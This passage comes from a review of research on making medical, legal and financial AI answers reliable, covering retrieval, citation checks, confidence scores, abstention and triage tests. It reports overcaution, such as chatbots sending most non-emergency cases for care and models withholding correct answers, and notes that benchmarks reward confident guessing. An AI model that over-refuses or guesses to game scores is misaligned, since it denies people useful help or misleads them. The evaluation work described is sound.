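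Commercial comparisons also don't isolate the effect of retrieval. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated OpenEvidence, a medical tool that retrieves literature, above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for accuracy and completeness. This result is useful to a doctor choosing a product, but the products differ in other ways besides retrieval.

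### Do the citations support the answers?

One simple method is to tell the model to cite a retrieved passage for every claim. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026) tested this in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, using six open models and 500 medical exam questions. Even under the strict instruction, their software marked 87% to 88% of the sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as unsupported.

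The true share is probably much lower. The software compares strings of characters, so a correct paraphrase can count as unsupported, and a false sentence can pass if it copies most of its source, as when "do not exceed 4 grams" becomes "exceed 4 grams". Measuring overlap therefore can't establish Pawlik and Deniziak's conclusion that strict citation is the safest of their prompts. They also found that some models answered correctly from their training without using the passages, and cited sources that didn't exist.

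Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) used GPT-4 to do this and found that it agreed with doctors 88% of the time. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the models tested had significant limitations as providers of trustworthy references. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues) reports better citations from a method that searches for evidence in several passes.

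Dead or invented links are easier to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own citations. Afterwards, on questions from many fields, 0.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links and 1.8% of GPT-5.1's were hallucinated. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Of the 157 medical studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only 14% verified the evidence in fine detail, and 30% tested the search separately from the answer.

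The system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* checks each claim against the heart guidelines and rewrites claims that fail. Of the 284 hallucinations that auditors confirmed, 26 remained in the final answers, in line with the study's estimate of a roughly tenfold reduction. But rewriting introduced 17 new errors and six more had other causes, which brings the total to 49 and the net reduction closer to sixfold. The sixfold figure also leaves out any false claims that the checker accepted.

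### Financial questions

None of these studies tested financial questions. Their findings about search probably carry over, but the answer to a question about a company's accounts often isn't stated in the documents. The system has to find several figures and calculate the answer from them, and either step can fail.

Suppose an investor asks for a company's operating margin in 2025, which is its operating income divided by its revenue. The annual report gives an operating income of $60 million and revenue of $480 million, so the margin is 12.5%. Two quite different mistakes lead to the same wrong answer:

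| What happened | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures and formula | 60 ÷ 480 | 12.5% |
| The search returned an "adjusted" income of $72 million, which leaves out some costs | 72 ÷ 480 | 15% |
| The search was right, but the model used the previous year's revenue of $400 million | 60 ÷ 400 | 15% |

Better search would prevent the 72 ÷ 480 mistake but not the other. A calculator would fix neither, because the arithmetic is right in both. It helps only when the model sets up the right calculation but gets the wrong result. Citation checks also need adapting, because no passage contains "12.5%". The checker has to trace both inputs to the report, confirm that they refer to the same year and definition, and redo the calculation.

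Small error rates build up across the steps. To say how the margin changed from one year to the next, the system needs four figures. If it finds each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and does the calculation correctly 98% of the time, it gets every step right about 80% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.98). Testers can separate the two sources of error by asking each question twice, once with the system finding the figures itself and once with the correct figures supplied. Errors that remain when the correct figures are supplied come from the calculation.

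Consumer questions about money more often depend on a current rule or rate, such as the British savings allowance and deposit-protection limit that chatbots got wrong in Which?'s tests. Web search should help with these. In *Look It Up* (2025), a test on general factual questions, search corrected 309 of GPT-5's wrong answers, left 109 wrong, and made 22 right answers wrong. This suggests that search is usually worth using for facts that change. The test didn't measure the error rate for financial advice, where pages that sell products compete with official ones and the right answer may depend on the person's tax position or debts.

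### Does specialist training reduce errors?

Developers fine-tune models for a domain in three main ways. One is continued pre-training, which trains the model to predict text from medical journals, court opinions or company filings. This makes the model more likely to produce the field's vocabulary and common facts. It should help less with a dosing threshold that appears in a single guideline, for the same reason that models get birthdays wrong when their training data rarely mentions them.

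Instruction tuning trains a model on example questions with good answers. It can teach the model to ask about allergies or to state which country's law applies. But if the example answers contain facts the model never learned, training rewards it for making specific claims without a basis, and the model may do the same with other questions.

To improve factual accuracy with preference training, developers can generate several answers to a question, check their claims against reliable sources, and train the model on pairs of these answers to make the more accurate one in each pair more probable. A model can also do well in this training by making fewer or vaguer claims, so a fair test must measure completeness as well as errors.

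Medical models often compare well with general ones. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Google's MedGemma 27B outscored two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions, but those models come from other developers and differ from it in far more than medical training. Gemma 3, the general model from which Google built MedGemma, is a better comparison. When Feldman and colleagues tested both with retrieval, MedGemma 27B scored 99.2% and Gemma 3 27B scored 98.9%. Scores this close to 100% left little room for a difference, so the test shows only that medical training adds little when the retrieved text already contains the answer.

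Without retrieval, three medical models scored 37% to 42% on Lee and colleagues' rare cases, while six general models scored 45% to 56%. The gap shows that a specialist label is a poor guide to accuracy, but not that medical training made the models worse, since the general models included some of the strongest available. MedGemma improved a great deal with retrieval, but about a third of the errors it made when given the right report came mainly from failing to extract or use the answer in it.

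Models may also need to get better at applying medical knowledge more than they need to learn more of it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material. The models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on guideline knowledge, so training them on more guidelines would mostly teach them what they already know. On real-world laboratory cases, they scored between 0.182 and 0.447. In those cases they were fairly good at picking out the clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching evidence to the patient (0.165).

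Specialist training of the search program has had mixed results too. MedCPT, a search model trained on queries to the medical database PubMed, did no better overall than plain keyword search in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' tests, and Lee and colleagues got their best results with a general-purpose search model. Specialist training is more promising for the filter that Kim and colleagues trained on expert judgements, because it added a narrow skill that the larger system lacked.

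The medical results are only a rough guide for law and finance. None of the legal tests described earlier measured the same model before and after legal training. A model that learned a legal or financial rule in training may also keep stating it after a court overrules a case or a government changes an allowance, until someone retrains the model. The publisher of a retrieval collection can replace the outdated document the same day.

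## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong, and decline or refer?

A system can also reduce false answers by withholding the ones most likely to be false, without changing the model or its documents. This requires a confidence score that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model computes as it writes. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program can average the log probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This average reflects the model's confidence in its wording as well as in the fact. For example, a model may divide its probability between "twice a day" and "every 12 hours", so each looks uncertain even though they mean much the same.

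One can also ask the model how confident it is, even when the developer hides the probabilities, but the replies may barely vary. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), chatbots judged how urgently people in psychiatric case descriptions needed care. They reported "high" confidence in 95.6% of ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they missed.

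Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, first groups answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, if a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Ten answers that all give a dose of 5 mg have an entropy of 0. The entropy is 0.61 if seven give 5 mg and three give 10 mg, and 2.30 if all ten give different doses. This method takes more computation than a single answer, since the model has to write all ten and a program has to compare their meanings. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. It takes less computation to run, but developers first have to train it on answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

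Agreement measures don't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If most of its training text gives the UK's old deposit-protection limit of £85,000, the model may repeat that figure ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. Retrieval may not help, because a model that is given the same outdated page each time will tend to repeat the outdated answer.

### Calibration, ranking and the cost of declining

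To decide which answers to decline, a model needs a confidence score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a well-calibrated score may not do this. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer. Its score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Another model might report 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but declining every answer scored below 97% would remove all its errors.

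In practice, confidence scores don't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, so a model that declines when its confidence is low also withholds some correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If it instead declined the 300 questions where its confidence was lowest, it might avoid 140 errors but withhold 160 correct answers.

| Policy | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate |
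|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Decline 300 at random | 700 | about 140 | 20% |
| Decline the 300 least certain | 700 | 60 | 8.6% |

The error rate falls by more than half, but 160 people who would have got a right answer get no answer. A system that declines often also doesn't necessarily decline the right questions, as Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers showed.

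How much declining helps depends on the score used to decide which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared several scores on general factual questions, withholding the same share of answers with each. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy. The three small models they tested made far more errors than the model in the example, which makes it easier for a high share of the withheld answers to be wrong.

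If a model's confidence score is poor, using it to decide which questions to decline can slightly raise the error rate on the rest. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) derived confidence from how clearly the abstract of a medical study supported or contradicted parts of the question. The paper reports large reductions in error when models answer a smaller share of questions. Yet when each of the six models declined the fifth of biomedical questions it was least certain about, its error rate on the rest was higher than its rate on the full set. GPT-4o mini's rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

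Developers can also train a model to decline, for instance by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and scoring "I don't know" in between. Zhang and colleagues found that one such method, TruthRL, outperformed a good separate confidence score mostly because its training had also made the model's answers more accurate. They then trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe to choose which answers to withhold. When both approaches answered the same share of questions, the error rate with the probe was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. Using a probe also lets a hospital and a trivia app set different cut-offs for the same model, whereas a model trained to decline has roughly one fixed level of caution. Accuracy training weakened some of the confidence scores, especially for a Llama model, so developers need to refit the probe afterwards.

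### When is an answer worth giving?

The right cut-off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 50%, an error costs 1 point, at 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9. Someone who thinks a wrong drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good should set the threshold at 95%. Unlike ranking, this rule needs calibrated confidence.

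Most tests of language models reward guessing because they don't penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by OpenAI researchers and a Georgia Tech co-author, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing a hallucination. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing.

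They propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. Separate hallucination tests already penalise errors, but developers have less reason to care about them when the best-known rankings reward guessing. A stated threshold also lets evaluators check whether a model becomes more cautious when the penalty for errors increases.

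### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer who doesn't trust a model's percentages can use test results to choose the cut-off, the confidence score below which the system declines to answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) starts with questions whose answers are known. The model answers them all, and each answer gets a confidence score and is marked right or wrong. For any cut-off, the developer can then count the errors among the answers the system would have given.

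That count could be low by chance, so the method uses a cautious upper estimate, the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose 500 test answers pass a cut-off and 20 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% upper bound is just under 6%, so the cut-off meets a 6% target but not a 5% one. Using more test questions would bring the bound closer to the observed rate. With 80 errors in 2,000 accepted answers, the observed rate is still 4%, but the bound falls to about 4.8%, which meets the 5% target.

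This calculation holds for one cut-off fixed in advance. Trying many and keeping the best gives more chances for a lucky result, so the proof requires a higher confidence level for each, such as 99.5% instead of 95% for ten cut-offs. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou skip that correction and try every score in the test set as a cut-off, which the proof doesn't strictly cover.

They tested the method on trivia questions with small, older models, using semantic entropy from ten answers per question.

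| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Share answered, 5% target | Share answered, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | almost 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 52% |

Llama made more errors than the larger Qwen model but could answer more questions while meeting the 5% target, presumably because its scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. For the smallest model, no cut-off met the target in 34 of 100 random splits of the data.

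The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. A cut-off chosen using questions about common complaints may fail on rare diseases, and one chosen before a change in tax law may fail afterwards. The guarantee covers the overall error rate and does not make any single answer safe. An overall rate of 5% could combine 1% on questions about colds with 30% on questions about drug interactions. The guarantee also depends on what the marker counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou accepted a trivia answer if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, a standard that might accept £85,000 when the correct figure is £120,000.

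### Do models decline the right questions?

Many questions should not get a direct answer because they leave out necessary information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. They collected 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright, and counted a caveat or a request for clarification as abstention. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details, models almost never abstained when they should have.

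Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them less likely to abstain. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models their developers had built them from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing missing details. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a weak guide to current models.

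*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) covers only medicine. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, contains versions of multiple-choice exam questions with an added option to abstain, with key details removed, or with both changes. Adding the option raised models' uncertainty and abstention much more than removing the details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

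That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because a model that could detect missing information should abstain much more often when the details are removed. Human annotators judged abstention appropriate for 77.6% of a sample of the altered questions, but the model abstained on 13.2% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, slightly below the 77.6% expected if it had picked questions at random. These percentages match a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them appropriate, which is too small to show much about how well the model chose when to abstain.

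Giving a model the option to abstain can also cause it to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) added "Unknown" as an answer option to true-or-false logic problems that all had a definite answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points across three small recent models, including GPT-5.4 nano. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

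When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the models the questions they had skipped, about 66% of the answers were correct. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could apparently solve some of these problems, but far from all. On medical exam questions with four choices, adding the option lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The artifact is therefore a reason to test the exact wording of an instruction to abstain, but a weaker reason to avoid such instructions in medicine.

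### Disclaimers and triage

Referral differs from abstention because even a correct answer may need a professional to act on it. The simplest referral is a fixed disclaimer. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The same disclaimer applies to a cold and a stroke, so it doesn't help the reader tell which one needs a doctor. There seems to be little good evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do.

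A triage rule sorts cases by urgency. Evaluations need to count both the people it fails to send for care and the people it sends unnecessarily, because a system that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, collected 960 responses to 60 case descriptions by varying details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. It recommended more urgent care than needed in 83 of 128 responses to cases suitable for home care, mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment.

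The 52% figure for missed emergencies drew wide attention, but it is based on four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one of the misses, the chatbot identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in 128 responses about textbook cases such as stroke.

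How often models miss emergencies also depends on the test's format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergencies to six other leading models. With the original instructions, which demand one of four letters, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the case was written as an ordinary patient's message, they under-triaged 50% of the time if they answered freely and 21% if they answered with a letter. In every free-text miss, the model recommended getting care the same day, which graders scored one level below "emergency department now". In a differently written asthma case, however, three models that missed the emergency when answering with a letter caught it every time in free text. The 52% is thus a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies, though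 Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

ChatGPT Health also showed crisis messages inconsistently. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. It showed the banner in none of the 16 responses when the description also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

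Other tests found fewer missed emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, which missed 5.5% of emergencies, each time by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours, but were far too cautious in non-emergency cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, found large differences between newer models.

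| Test | Urgent cases missed | Recommendations that were too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 emergencies (52%) | 83 of 128 home-care cases (65%) |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatry | 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) | 763 of 1,259 non-emergencies (61%) |
| ChatGPT-5.5, breathing problems | 4 of 50 high-risk cases (8%) | 8 of 150 responses (5%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, breathing problems | 8 of 50 high-risk cases (16%) | 10 of 150 responses (7%) |
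| Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 11 of 50 high-risk cases (22%) | 11 of 150 responses (7%) |

The table can't be used to rank the products because the last column uses different denominators and the breathing study also accepted some recommendations next to the ideal one. Within the breathing study, ChatGPT-5.5 missed the fewest high-risk cases without sending more people for care needlessly. *Large language models for late-life depression* found a similar pattern: ChatGPT under-triaged in 10.0% of responses and over-triaged in 7.8%, compared with 22.2% and 11.1% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

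Referral by fixed rules also produces errors. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the British health service's online symptom checker sent four of five emergencies to hospital and directed the fifth, a sudden form of glaucoma, to a call with a nurse. ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five but were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five cases are too few to show which approach is safer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. In one of the reviewed studies, 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours, so even a correct referral may not lead to care.

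All these tests concern health. A comparable legal test would count how often a chatbot fails to refer someone with an imminent filing deadline to a lawyer, and how often it refers someone who only needs a form. In a financial test, the urgent case might be a person about to transfer their savings to a fraudster.

### A professional who approves the advice

In another design, the model prepares the case and a professional decides what to tell the person. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI (2025)* tested Google's g-AMIE, which interviews a patient, withholds individual medical advice, and drafts a summary, a diagnosis and a plan for a physician to review. The study compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians under the same restrictions in 60 simulated cases.

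g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0% of cases. Raters preferred its diagnoses and plans, and it scored 64.2% on drawing out red-flag symptoms, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A reviewing physician may still miss a danger that never came up in the interview. Because a physician reviewed the work of all three groups, the comparison doesn't show how many errors the review itself removed.

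Lawyers already work this way when they check an AI draft before filing it. As *Farris* showed, errors can remain after this check, so a test of this design should plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.
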